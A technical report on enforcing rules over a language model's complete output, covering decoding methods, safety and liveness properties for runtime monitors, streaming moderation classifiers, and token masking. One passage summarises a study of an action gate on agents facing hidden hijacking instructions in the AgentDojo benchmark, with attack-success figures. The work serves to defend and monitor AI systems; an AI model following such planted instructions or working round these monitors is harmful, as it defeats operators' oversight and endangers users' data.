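# Enforcing constraints on a language model's complete output during decoding

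## How decoding works and what a whole-output constraint is

A large language model is a statistical model of text that produces its output in small pieces, one after another. Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, and constrained decoding is decoding that keeps the text within stated rules. Developers mostly use it to enforce a format. For example, an application that expects JSON, a common data format, cannot read a reply with a missing bracket. Developers also use it to enforce safety and privacy rules, many of which apply to the reply as a whole. A hospital may allow messages that name a patient and messages that describe a diagnosis, but forbid any message that does both. No single word breaks such a rule, and a procedure that chooses one word at a time may have made the name final long before it reaches the diagnosis.

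### Tokens, probabilities and complete outputs

The pieces, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, called next-token probabilities. These probabilities depend on the prompt and on the prefix, the output generated so far.

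The softmax never yields exactly zero, so every token remains possible at every step. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can make a forbidden text rarer but cannot reduce its probability to zero. A strict guarantee has to come from the decoding procedure or from a check on its output.

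One entry in the vocabulary, the end-of-sequence token, marks the end of the text. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, count a sequence as complete when it ends in this token and contains it nowhere earlier. The probability of a complete output y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, is then the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

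The bar means "given", and the last factor is the probability of stopping at that point. The prompt is left out because it stays fixed. This is the autoregressive factorisation, and it makes the probability of any one finished text easy to compute. That probability is usually tiny. For example, a text of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003.

Deployed systems also stop generating for reasons other than an end-of-sequence token. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, distinguishes replies that ended naturally from those that reached the caller's token limit, those that filled the model's context window and those that the model declined to give. A reply cut off at a limit is not a complete output in the formal sense, but the user may still see it, so whoever writes a rule for whole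 outputs has to decide how to treat truncated ones. For example, if every reply must close with a warning, a truncated reply may end before the warning appears.

### Greedy choice, random sampling and beam search

Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at every step. It is fast and gives the same result each time, but it may not produce the most probable text. Suppose one first token has a probability of 0.55 and leads to two equally likely endings, while another has a probability of 0.45 and leads to only one ending. Greedy decoding chooses the 0.55 token and produces a text with probability 0.275, although the other token would have led to a text with probability 0.45.

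Random sampling draws each token according to its probability. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note that drawing tokens in order this way is mathematically the same as drawing a complete output from p in one go. This equivalence holds at least as long as no constraint applies. The practical weakness of random sampling is the long tail of unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens them, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95. Both adjustments also change the distribution over complete outputs, so a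 claim that a method preserves "the model's distribution" is precise only if it specifies whether that means the distribution before or after them.

Beam search looks for the most probable complete output without trying every possibility. It keeps a fixed number k of prefixes, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the k most probable results. With k = 1, it is greedy decoding. Beam search works well for translation, where the input largely fixes the output, but according to Aboulalaâ, chat systems had largely abandoned it by 2026 because the most probable text tends to be short, bland or repetitive. In an extreme case, Welleck and colleagues report that Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search on translation models in 2019 and often found that the most probable translation was empty.

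Users of hosted models often cannot choose among these procedures. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature and top-p threshold of its kimi-k2.6 model and returns one reply per request. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting (top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens) that a caller sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In such cases, only the model's operator can use methods that alter next-token probabilities, but users can still apply methods that only compare finished replies.

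### Rules that apply to the whole output

A whole-output constraint is a set of allowed complete outputs. Papers describe this set in different ways. Kim and colleagues use a function b(y) that equals 1 for allowed outputs and 0 for all others. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining the meaning of generated text, uses a predicate that accepts some strings and rejects the rest. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) counts an output as accepted only if its text is in the allowed set and its last token is the end-of-sequence token. All of these definitions apply to the complete output rather than to single tokens or steps.

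The definition includes a ban on a single word, where the allowed outputs are those without the word. This ban is easy to enforce because each violation is confined to one place in the output. Many providers let developers submit a list of tokens to suppress. If the word spans several tokens, the decoder can catch it by checking only the last few tokens.

A rule against combining certain facts can't be checked by looking at one place in the output, because the facts may appear pages apart. For example, guidance on de-identification under US health privacy law from HHS, the federal health department, explains that a name or telephone number alone is not necessarily protected information, since phone books list both, but the same name listed with a health condition is. Rules about order also depend on more than one part of the output. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a method for generating action plans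 for robots and other embodied agents, separates the format of a plan, which a test on each token can enforce, from the requirement that the actions make sense as a sequence. A plan can be valid JSON and still have the robot pick up an object before walking over to it.

Length is also a property of the whole output. Pachet and Roy treat the case of verse, where each token has a number of syllables and the total must be exactly, for example, twelve. Every token contributes to the total, and none is wrong in itself. A required closing warning is different because the rule is broken by an omission. A reply about drug dosage lacks the warning until it appears, so we can tell whether it was left out only when the reply ends.

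Violations of a limit on cumulative disclosure are perhaps the hardest to see in any short stretch of text. A birth date, a postcode and an admission date may each be harmless alone but identify one person together, which is why the standard that HHS describes also covers information that could identify someone when combined with other information. A rule might allow at most two such details per reply. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) takes a similar approach to copyright by setting a total budget for how far generation may depart from a reference model that counts as safe. Each step uses part of this budget. The budget limits the distribution from which the text is drawn, not the individual text, so it is related to a whole-output constraint but is not an instance of one.

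Many safety criteria are matters of degree, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a reply is to be toxic. Welleck and colleagues treat graded scores and yes-or-no conditions as variants of one problem, that of sampling from the model's distribution after reweighting it by some criterion on the finished sequence. A graded score becomes a constraint, as this report uses the term, once someone sets a threshold, which is then part of the rule.

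### Four different goals

A constraint determines which outputs are acceptable, but not which of them a system should return or how often it may return nothing. Four goals are relevant here, and a method can meet one while failing another badly.

Constrained decoding must at least return only allowed outputs. *ChopChop* calls this property soundness, a term from logic. Soundness alone is a weak requirement because, as Kim and colleagues observe, a model that produces the same acceptable sentence for every prompt satisfies it.

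A more ambitious aim is to find the best complete output that is allowed, meaning the one to which the model gives the highest probability. This suits tasks with one right answer, such as translating a question into a database query. But probability is only a stand-in for quality, and the empty translations show that the best output in this sense can be useless.

Other applications need variety, or need the model to behave as it normally would apart from the forbidden cases. The appropriate target for them is the exact conditional distribution. To obtain it, add up the probabilities of all allowed outputs, which gives the allowed mass Z, and divide:

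p(y | allowed) = p(y) / Z for every allowed y, and 0 for every forbidden one

The division preserves the proportions among allowed outputs. If one output was twice as likely as another before, it still is. Kim and colleagues describe this distribution as the closest to the original model's among all distributions that never break the rule, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. *ChopChop* also defines a weaker property, completeness, which requires only that every allowed output keep some chance of appearing. A method can be sound and complete and still get the proportions badly wrong. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that token masking, which blocks unsuitable next tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, generally distorts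 the proportions.

A system that always returns the best allowed output generally cannot also sample from the exact conditional distribution, because exact sampling returns that output only with its conditional probability. Both goals are difficult, since Pachet and Roy proved that finding the best allowed output and computing the total probability of all allowed outputs are computationally hard in general.

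Abstention means returning a refusal or a fixed fallback because no allowed output was found. A system that always abstains never breaks the rule, provided the fallback text itself complies, but it is useless, so the goal is to abstain rarely. The allowed mass, Z, affects how often a system abstains because it is also the chance that one random sample is allowed. When Z is one in a thousand, a system limited to ten samples will find no allowed output about 99% of the time. When Z is zero, abstention is the only correct response. Developers can still try again after a refusal, and Anthropic advises them to retry most refused requests on another of its models.

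### A small example with fixed numbers

Suppose a hospital assistant writes replies of three tokens. Step 1 either names the patient (N, with probability 0.6) or keeps the patient anonymous (A, 0.4). Step 2 is always the same filler, F. Step 3 gives a diagnosis (D, 0.7) or a general remark (G, 0.3), with these probabilities regardless of the earlier tokens. The end-of-sequence token always comes next, so we omit it. The rule forbids any reply that contains both N and D.

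| Output | What the reply contains | Model's probability | Status | Exact conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | name and diagnosis | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | forbidden | 0 |
| AFD | diagnosis without a name | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | allowed | 0.28 / 0.58 ≈ 0.483 |
| NFG | name and general remark | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | allowed | 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.310 |
| AFG | general remark without a name | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | allowed | 0.12 / 0.58 ≈ 0.207 |

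The allowed outputs have a total probability of 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.58. The most probable output, NFD, is forbidden, and the most probable allowed output is AFD. The filler F adds no content, but it ensures that no two neighbouring tokens contain the whole violation. In a real reply, F might stand for several paragraphs.

The example treats the two choices as independent, which a real model is unlikely to do, so that any link between them must come from the rule. In the model's own distribution, a reply is equally likely to contain a diagnosis whether or not it names the patient. Among the allowed outputs, every reply that names the patient ends in a general remark, while seven in ten of the anonymous replies give a diagnosis. The share of anonymous replies also rises, from 0.4 in the model's distribution to 0.69 in the exact conditional distribution, even though the rule permits naming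 the patient when the reply gives no diagnosis.

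## What a monitor can enforce when text is released as it is written

Chat services often stream their replies, so the user starts reading while the model is still generating text. Once a patient's name is on the screen, the service cannot take it back, and if a diagnosis comes next, it can only stop the reply. A service can instead check the complete reply before showing it, but this makes the user wait. This choice also affects which rules the service can enforce. Computer security researchers worked out most of the theory before large language models existed, in studies of programs that supervise other programs.

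### Safety, liveness and monitors that can only stop

In this theory, a monitor reads a running program's actions one at a time and can intervene before each takes effect. For text, each token is an action and the reply is the complete run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, judge a monitor by two standards. Soundness, as before, means that everything the monitor releases obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor does not change any run that already obeys the rule.

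The computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formalised two basic kinds of property in the 1980s. For finite sequences, with P(σ) meaning that the sequence σ obeys the rule, the definitions are:

- **Safety:** if P(σ) is false, then P(τ) is false for every τ that begins with σ.
- **Liveness:** for every σ, there is some τ that begins with σ and for which P(τ) is true.

Once an output violates a safety property, therefore, no continuation can repair it. The term is technical and unrelated to harmlessness, so a rule that every reply must open with an insult is a safety property. For finite sequences, a safety property is the same as a prefix-closed rule, under which every prefix of an allowed sequence is also allowed. A liveness property is one that any finite sequence can still be extended to satisfy. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety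 property and a liveness property.

In 2000 Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a sequence u breaks the rule but a longer sequence uv obeys it. After the program produces u, the monitor cannot determine whether v will follow. It releases a violation if it lets u through and the program then stops, but it may cut off a valid run if it halts the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that halting monitors can enforce a safety property exactly when a program can decide whether any finite sequence obeys it and the empty sequence counts as valid. The empty sequence must be valid because a monitor that blocks everything still leaves an empty output.

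The hospital rule against combining a name with a diagnosis is a safety property, since nothing the model adds later can undo a violation. A halting monitor can enforce it as the text streams. In the example with fixed numbers, the monitor leaves the three allowed replies unchanged and cuts NFD to NF. The user never sees a violation, but 42% of replies break off after the filler.

Suppose every factual claim must have a source somewhere after it. A claim breaks this rule until its source appears, and the source can always appear later. Similarly, if advice about drug dosage must end with a warning, the warning can always come later. Both rules are liveness properties, so a monitor that can only halt cannot enforce either transparently.

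### What a monitor gains by holding text back

An edit automaton is a mathematical model of a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. Ligatti and colleagues show that such a monitor can enforce any decidable property of finite runs, again provided that the empty sequence is valid. The monitor holds back every action until the sequence so far satisfies the property, then releases everything it has held. If the sequence never satisfies the property again, the monitor will have released only the longest prefix that did. Databases similarly hold a transaction's changes until the whole transaction succeeds.

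This extra power comes from delaying actions. Ligatti and colleagues also consider monitors that must release each action of a valid run before reading the next. Under this lockstep requirement, if the program can produce any sequence of actions, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, just like monitors that can only halt the program. Inserting and suppressing actions doesn't help because once a monitor has altered an invalid prefix, it can no longer let a valid continuation of that prefix through unchanged.

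The amount of text that a monitor must hold back therefore depends on the rule:

| Rule | If the service shows every token at once | Text to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Never a name with a diagnosis | Enforceable by stopping before the second of the two | None |
| Every claim has a later source | Not enforceable without altering valid replies | Everything from an unsourced claim until no claim lacks a source |
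| The reply ends with a warning | Not enforceable without altering valid replies | Everything since the last warning, which is usually the whole reply |

The condition about the empty sequence also matters in practice because the warning rule, read literally, forbids an empty reply. A monitor that finds no valid text therefore can't return nothing, and the operator needs a fallback that complies with the rule, such as a refusal followed by the warning.

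For programs that may run forever, Ligatti and colleagues prove that, with one unusual exception, edit automata can enforce only properties under which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. In an endless transcript, every claim could eventually get its source while a new claim always arrives before the previous claim's source does. The transcript would obey the sourcing rule, but the monitor would never reach a point where it could release anything. Chat replies avoid this problem because they end, but overlapping claims can still keep the user waiting until the last line.

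All of this assumes that the program may stop at any moment and that the monitor has no control over how it ends. A decoder usually has such control. It can block the end-of-sequence token until the warning has appeared, or add the warning itself. The 2003 analysis covers comparable cases, such as a system that adds instructions to close all open files wherever a program can exit. A monitor can then let the program open a file because the file will be closed before the program exits. More generally, if an unfinished sequence can never be the final output, a monitor that can insert actions may release an invalid prefix as long as it can compute an ending that makes the sequence valid.

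A service can therefore stream dosage advice and still guarantee the warning if it reserves enough of the token limit to append a stock one. Appending text is less useful for the sourcing rule, because a monitor cannot supply a genuine source for a claim that has none. Ligatti and colleagues note a similar limit in computer security, where a monitor may be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key.

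### Actions that cannot be taken back

A monitor can withhold text in chat because the model does not need the reader's reaction to finish its reply. AI agents, which are models that call software tools, often need a response to one action before they can continue. If an agent needs the answer to an email, for example, the monitor must decide whether to let the email go out before the answer arrives.

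In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) determines which constraints can still be enforced in this setting. Each time an agent proposes an action, a gate allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another, and actions can't be undone once they take effect. The running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. It must not send personal information to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, or send anything after the user has revoked its access.

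Theorem 1 gives an exact condition. A gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which sequences of actions are still acceptable. The memory in question consists of a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of stored values and some counters, such as a running total for each recipient. For gates that can run any computation, the memory condition becomes simply that a program can decide whether a sequence is still acceptable. (The theorem also assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information, which in practice come from a fallible classifier.)

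The proof that only safety properties qualify extends Schneider's argument to endless sequences of actions. If a policy is not a safety property, there is a forbidden endless sequence whose every prefix also begins some permitted sequence. A transparent gate must allow each action in the forbidden sequence because the agent may still be following a permitted one, so it allows the whole sequence. Ray shows that the argument also applies to gates that make random choices.

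Proposition 1 illustrates the difference from edit automata with the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton enforces this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide about the payment immediately. Allowing the payment breaks the policy if no confirmation follows, and blocking it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. Substitution doesn't help, since an equivalent payment raises the same problem and a different action alters a valid run. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring confirmation before payment, which makes the policy a safety property. Similarly, a monitor can enforce the sourcing rule on streamed text if each source has to come before the claim it supports.

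Gates have drawbacks even for policies they can enforce. Ray ran an agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was present. Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so recordings of an agent without a gate don't reliably predict how it will behave with one.

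### Recognising a violation is easier than preventing it

A simple program can check the sourcing rule on a finished reply. If one source covers all the claims before it, the program needs only one bit of memory. It sets the bit when it reads a claim and clears it when it reads a source, and the reply complies if the bit is clear at the end. Computer scientists call a rule regular if a program with a fixed amount of memory can check it.

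Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, prove that some regular rules cannot be enforced online. They study web security, where several programs process the same request in turn, and show that a chain of such programs can enforce a regular rule faithfully if and only if the rule is prefix-closed. Their counterexample has two events, a risk marker r and a challenge c, and requires a c after every r. The sequence rc is valid, so the enforcer must forward r as soon as it arrives. But r alone is invalid, and nothing at that point indicates whether c will follow.

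This theorem does not contradict the result on edit automata, because Alpay and Alpay's definition of transparency forbids delay. It is close to the older lockstep result, restricted to programs with finite memory. It matters in practice because a perfect checker for finished replies may be useless for deciding what to stream.

A monitor that only observes can still report when the text so far has determined whether the reply satisfies the rule. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe monitors that return a verdict of true, false or inconclusive after each prefix. In the hospital example, the verdict is true as soon as the first token is A, because only the first step can name the patient. If the first token is N, the verdict remains inconclusive until the third token. For a rule about how the reply ends, the verdict normally remains inconclusive until the reply is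 over.

### How much history a monitor needs

Even when a rule is enforceable on streamed text, the monitor must remember enough of the text to check the rule. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study this problem for shields, which are monitors that restrict a controller's actions. For a vehicle, a limit on position depends only on the current position, a limit on speed depends on two consecutive positions, and a limit on acceleration depends on three. In general, a property of order k is a condition on k + 1 consecutive states.

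A shield for a property of order k provably needs to remember only the last k states, because the proposed next state completes the window being checked. For every k ≥ 2, there is also provably a property of order k that no shield with a memory of k − 1 states can enforce. In the proof, the environment reveals a bit, the controller passes through k − 1 identical cells, and it must then reproduce the bit. A shield that remembers only k − 1 states has only the identical cells in memory by then, so it cannot check the bit.

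The hospital example has much the same structure with k = 2. A monitor that stores only the latest token holds F before the third step, whether the reply began with N or A. It could still be sound by blocking every diagnosis, but it would then block AFD, the most probable allowed reply.

If the filler stands for several paragraphs, a monitor that stores a window of recent tokens needs a very long window. Computing a shield in advance also becomes slow, because the worst-case time grows with the number of possible windows. A vocabulary of ten thousand tokens gives a trillion possible three-token windows.

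The lower bound applies only to monitors that store a window of recent states. A monitor that stores a well-chosen summary instead can need much less memory. One bit recording whether the patient's name has appeared is enough for the hospital rule, however long the filler is. A rule that allows at most two identifying details needs a small counter, if the monitor can detect such details.

Ray shows, however, that if policies can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether a counter is zero, no program can decide in general whether a given policy ever forbids anything.

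### What it costs to wait, and what it costs not to

Several research groups have compared moderating replies after they are finished with moderating them as they stream. Their classifiers look for harmful content rather than violations of a precise rule, but the comparisons indicate how much accuracy depends on having the whole text. Most of the results are F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a classifier catches every harmful reply and flags no harmless ones.

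Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete replies. It scored 92.75 when it judged complete replies, but only 78.60 when it judged them token by token. Most of the loss came from false alarms, as the share of harmless replies it correctly passed fell from 93% to 63%. They also trained a monitor of the same size for streaming, which scored 97.45 and, on average, needed to read only the first 18% of a harmful reply.

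That monitor can wait for several suspicious tokens, up to ten in the experiments, before it stops the reply. Waiting reduces false alarms and may be acceptable for insults, but in the hospital case a single token completes the violation.

Li and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on parts of one dataset. Average scores over six benchmarks in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) suggest that streaming still reduces accuracy somewhat. A classifier for complete replies scored 83.6, and its streaming counterpart scored 80.4. A new streaming classifier that estimates where a reply is heading scored 81.9. On a separate set of 813 unsafe replies, the new classifier intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%.

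In 91% of those replies, the unsafe sentence was the first. The test therefore provides little evidence about rules like the hospital's, where a violation may depend on details several paragraphs apart, and none about missing warnings.

The main drawback of withholding text is delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates replies averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of roughly a sentence each, with a classifier that takes 36 milliseconds per check. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds to the generation time, while pausing to check after every chunk adds 576 milliseconds. The paper's own system checks each chunk while the model generates the next one, and it also adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the checks can't keep up with generation and the delay rises to about 103 milliseconds.

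These figures don't include the user's main inconvenience, which is waiting for text to appear. At 40 tokens per second, a 160-token reply takes four seconds to generate, and a service that withholds it shows nothing during that time. With the overlapping checks, the first chunk could appear after about 0.3 seconds. Stopping early also saves computation. Across five benchmarks, the system intervened after, on average, between 5% and 27% of an unsafe reply, whereas a service that checks only finished replies generates all of it.

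In the older theory, edit automata get their power from delaying output. A service that holds back one sentence at a time uses a limited form of this delay, which is enough to enforce a rule that every claim must have its source in the same sentence. If the sources come in a list at the end, the service has to hold back everything from the first claim onwards.

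## Blocking tokens that cannot lead to an allowed output

Before choosing each token, a decoder can set the probability of every token that cannot lead to an allowed output to zero. This is called token masking, and it acts earlier than a monitor, which judges text the model has already chosen. Most software that makes language models write valid JSON or database queries relies on masking. Masking guarantees valid output only if the software can tell which tokens to block, and that depends on what text could follow each token. Even a perfect mask changes the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs.

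### Masking step by step

A masked decoder repeats the same loop for every token:

1. Look up the record of where the output stands with respect to the rule.
2. Find the tokens that the rule permits next.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Choose a token, by greedy choice, random sampling or beam search.
6. Update the record, and stop if the token was the end-of-sequence token.

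The end-of-sequence token is subject to the mask like any other, so the decoder cannot stop while the output is incomplete. In symbols, let m(x) be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens after a prefix x. Masking then draws the next token v from

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / m(x) if v is permitted, and 0 otherwise

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that analyses unfinished text against a grammar, for the second step. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) notes that if a finite automaton can check the rule, the permitted tokens depend only on the automaton's current state, not on the full prefix.

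The hospital rule again needs only one bit, for the patient's name. The mask removes a token only at the third step, and only if the reply began with N. It then removes D, which raises the probability of G from 0.3 to 1. The decoder never produces NFD and, unlike a halting monitor, never breaks off a reply.

Checking the whole vocabulary at every step can be slow. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) distinguishes this eager checking from lazy checking, in which the decoder chooses a token first and tests only that one. If the token fails, the decoder removes it and draws again, which gives the same probabilities as masking. Lazy checking often suffices because models mostly propose acceptable tokens. When *ChopChop* constrained TypeScript programs, 96.4% of the tokens it produced passed on the first try.

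### Dead ends

The second step needs a test for prefixes. The weaker test checks whether the prefix has already broken the rule, and the stronger one checks whether it can still be completed as an allowed output. For the hospital rule, both tests always give the same result, because any reply that has not yet broken the rule can end in a general remark.

Suppose the hospital also requires every reply to state a diagnosis, so that AFD is the only allowed reply. The token N breaks neither rule, so the weaker test permits it, and the model chooses it 60% of the time. At the third step, D would break the privacy rule and G would leave out the diagnosis, so no token is permitted. The decoder must either give up or go back, and it can't go back if the user has already read the text. A completability test avoids this problem by blocking N at the start.

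Applying the checker for finished outputs to every prefix would block too much, because some prefixes that fail the check can still become allowed outputs. *ChopChop* gives the example of adding a text variable to the number 1, which is a type error in a finished program. If the next characters are ".length", the program adds the length of the text instead and is valid. Similarly, if a model must write a sum of odd numbers, the prefix "1+2" fails the check but can still become "1+221".

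A token limit creates further dead ends. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prefix can still have a valid ending, but one that needs more tokens than are left. For example, a model that keeps opening nested JSON objects must close each one, and can run out of tokens before it does. Of the 14 earlier methods in the paper's comparison, eight ignore the number of tokens left, including the widely used libraries Outlines and XGrammar.

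The decoder can calculate the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state, and allow a token only if a valid ending would still fit within the token limit after it. Asadulaev (2026) proves in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* that this rule guarantees a valid output whenever the limit is long enough for one, and that no less restrictive rule does. In tests with tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid with the rule, and only three were valid without it.

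Reserving a fixed number of tokens for the ending is simpler but less reliable. The length of the ending depends on the state, so a small reserve leaves requirements unmet and a large one stops the model early, according to *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026). The decoder in that paper always keeps one complete valid ending that fits the limit. It departs from this ending only when the model prefers another token and the decoder has verified an ending that can follow it.

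These methods guarantee that the ending fits, but not that it reads well. If the output must end with a stock dosage warning that takes 20 tokens, the decoder must start the warning while at least 21 tokens remain, including one for the end-of-sequence token, and this may interrupt a sentence.

### Computing completability for automata and grammars

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and each token moves it from one state to the next. An output is valid if it ends in an accepting state. To find the completable prefixes, software searches backwards from the accepting states. States the search reaches are completable, and the others are dead. A shortest-path algorithm also finds the fewest tokens needed to reach an accepting state from each completable state. The software runs both computations once, before generation starts.

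*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025), which the group later called ABS, applies this to rules written in linear temporal logic over finite traces. This logic has operators such as "next", "eventually" and "until", so it can require certain words, exclude others or fix their order. Existing software turns the formula into an automaton. In one example, a text must mention a cat and a politician. "Cat" takes one token and "politician" takes three, so the distance at the start is five tokens, including the end-of-sequence token. It falls to four if "cat" appears first, or to two if "politician" does.

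TRIDENT combines these distances with beam search. It discards every prefix whose distance exceeds the number of tokens left. It also raises the scores of tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance, and raises them more as the token limit approaches. Collura and colleagues prove that the result satisfies the formula as long as a valid output fits within the limit when decoding starts. They don't claim that it is the best allowed output.

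On CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model must write a sentence that uses a given set of words, every TRIDENT output complied. Compared with the best earlier method, which looks ahead with a surrogate model, TRIDENT scored higher on two of four measures of text quality and slightly lower on the other two. In a harder version with a fixed word order, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with TRIDENT again complied every time, while GPT-4o, relying on the prompt alone, complied 73.9% of the time. The main limitation is that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

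Grammars for JSON or programming languages are harder to enforce because they allow nesting. The software must track every open bracket, usually on a stack, and since the stack can grow without limit, it has infinitely many possible states. Collura and colleagues' 2026 system limits the height of the stack and precomputes an estimate of the tokens needed to finish. The estimate is never too low, so the decoder keeps only prefixes it can finish, though it may also reject some that it could have finished. Collura and colleagues prove that every returned output follows the grammar, and that the decoder returns at least one output if the initial estimate is within the token limit.

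Masks for automata are quick to compute. A full table of transitions can be large (1.5 GB for one automaton with 1,970 states), but Asadulaev recomputes only the necessary row at each step. This takes 7 to 18 microseconds, while one run of the model takes 7 to 15 milliseconds. A mask can also save time, because when only one continuation is permitted, the decoder can write it without a separate run of the model. In six data-extraction tasks, this was true of 31% of tokens.

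### Computing completability for rules about meaning

No algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether an unfinished program can still be completed to behave as desired (the problem is undecidable). Systems that enforce rules about a program's behaviour therefore approximate the answer, depend on an external solver or restrict the kind of output.

*ChopChop* checks only approximately whether a prefix can lead to an allowed program. It builds a finite description of all the programs that could follow from the prefix, then applies functions called semantic pruners, which remove programs that break the rule. A prefix passes if any program remains. Users can enforce any rule for which they can write a pruner, and the paper tests equivalence to a reference program and correct use of types in part of TypeScript. The pruner for types removes only some of the invalid programs, because no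 pruner of this kind can remove exactly the invalid ones, so some prefixes that cannot lead to a valid program still pass.

The output is still always valid, because the decoder checks the finished program again before returning it. *ChopChop* also proves that if the pruner never removes a valid program, pruning does not reduce the probability of any valid output that ordinary top-p or top-k sampling could produce.

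Across three models and five temperatures, 86% of 1,080 TypeScript runs produced a program that compiled, compared with 72% without constraints. In the remaining 14%, the decoder ran out of time or tokens before it completed a valid program. With a grammar alone, only 60% of runs produced a program that compiled, because the grammar covered part of TypeScript and blocked valid code outside that part.

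*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check whether an unfinished program has a valid completion. It uses attribute grammars, which attach values to the parts of a program, such as the type of an expression, and include rules for calculating them. The system translates the unfinished program and its rules into logical constraints for the solver. This covers properties that depend on the values of variables and on the path a program takes. The tests used C programs, with rules against dividing by zero, using uninitialised variables and following null pointers, which point to nothing.

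The method is provably sound and complete if the solver always answers. In the experiments, 21.7% to 25.4% of queries timed out after five seconds. A conservative decoder then rejects the token, which preserves the guarantee but may block valid programs. A speculative decoder accepts the token, leaving open the possibility that a later query will resolve whether it was allowed. Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative version on 77 tasks, without backtracking. When the model began to follow a pointer it had not checked, the program almost always failed, because the model could continue only by naming another pointer already known to be safe.

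In *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026) restrict the output instead. Their method generates lists of settings, such as a laptop's processor, memory and battery, that must together satisfy a logical formula. For each setting, a constraint solver first calculates every value that can still be part of a complete solution, and the model chooses among these. If only one value remains, the program fills it in without calling the model. Previti and colleagues prove that this procedure never reaches a dead end and never excludes a valid solution.

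On 89 problems with up to several thousand variables, the solver took a median of 1.1% of the running time. On most problems, the method was faster than letting the model propose values and rejecting the unsuitable ones. It depends on the solver finishing, and one problem exceeded the 20-minute limit.

### How masking distorts the distribution

The distortion comes from the difference between asking whether a prefix can lead to an allowed output and asking how likely it is to do so. Let h(x) be the continuation probability of a prefix x, the probability that the model, continuing from x, ends with an allowed output. It is 1 for a complete allowed output and 0 for a complete forbidden one. For an unfinished prefix, it is the average over the possible next tokens:

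h(x) = sum over all tokens v of p(v | x) × h(xv)

By Bayes' rule, sampling from the exact conditional distribution requires these next-token probabilities:

p(v | x, allowed) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

A perfect mask permits v whenever h(xv) is greater than zero and gives it probability p(v | x) / m(x). It therefore treats every positive continuation probability as if it were 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) formally defines both distributions.

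In the hospital example, h(N) = 0.3, the probability of a general remark, and h(A) = 1. For the empty prefix, h is the allowed mass, 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58. Exact sampling therefore chooses N with probability 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.58 ≈ 0.310, but masking chooses it with probability 0.6 because both first tokens can lead to an allowed output.

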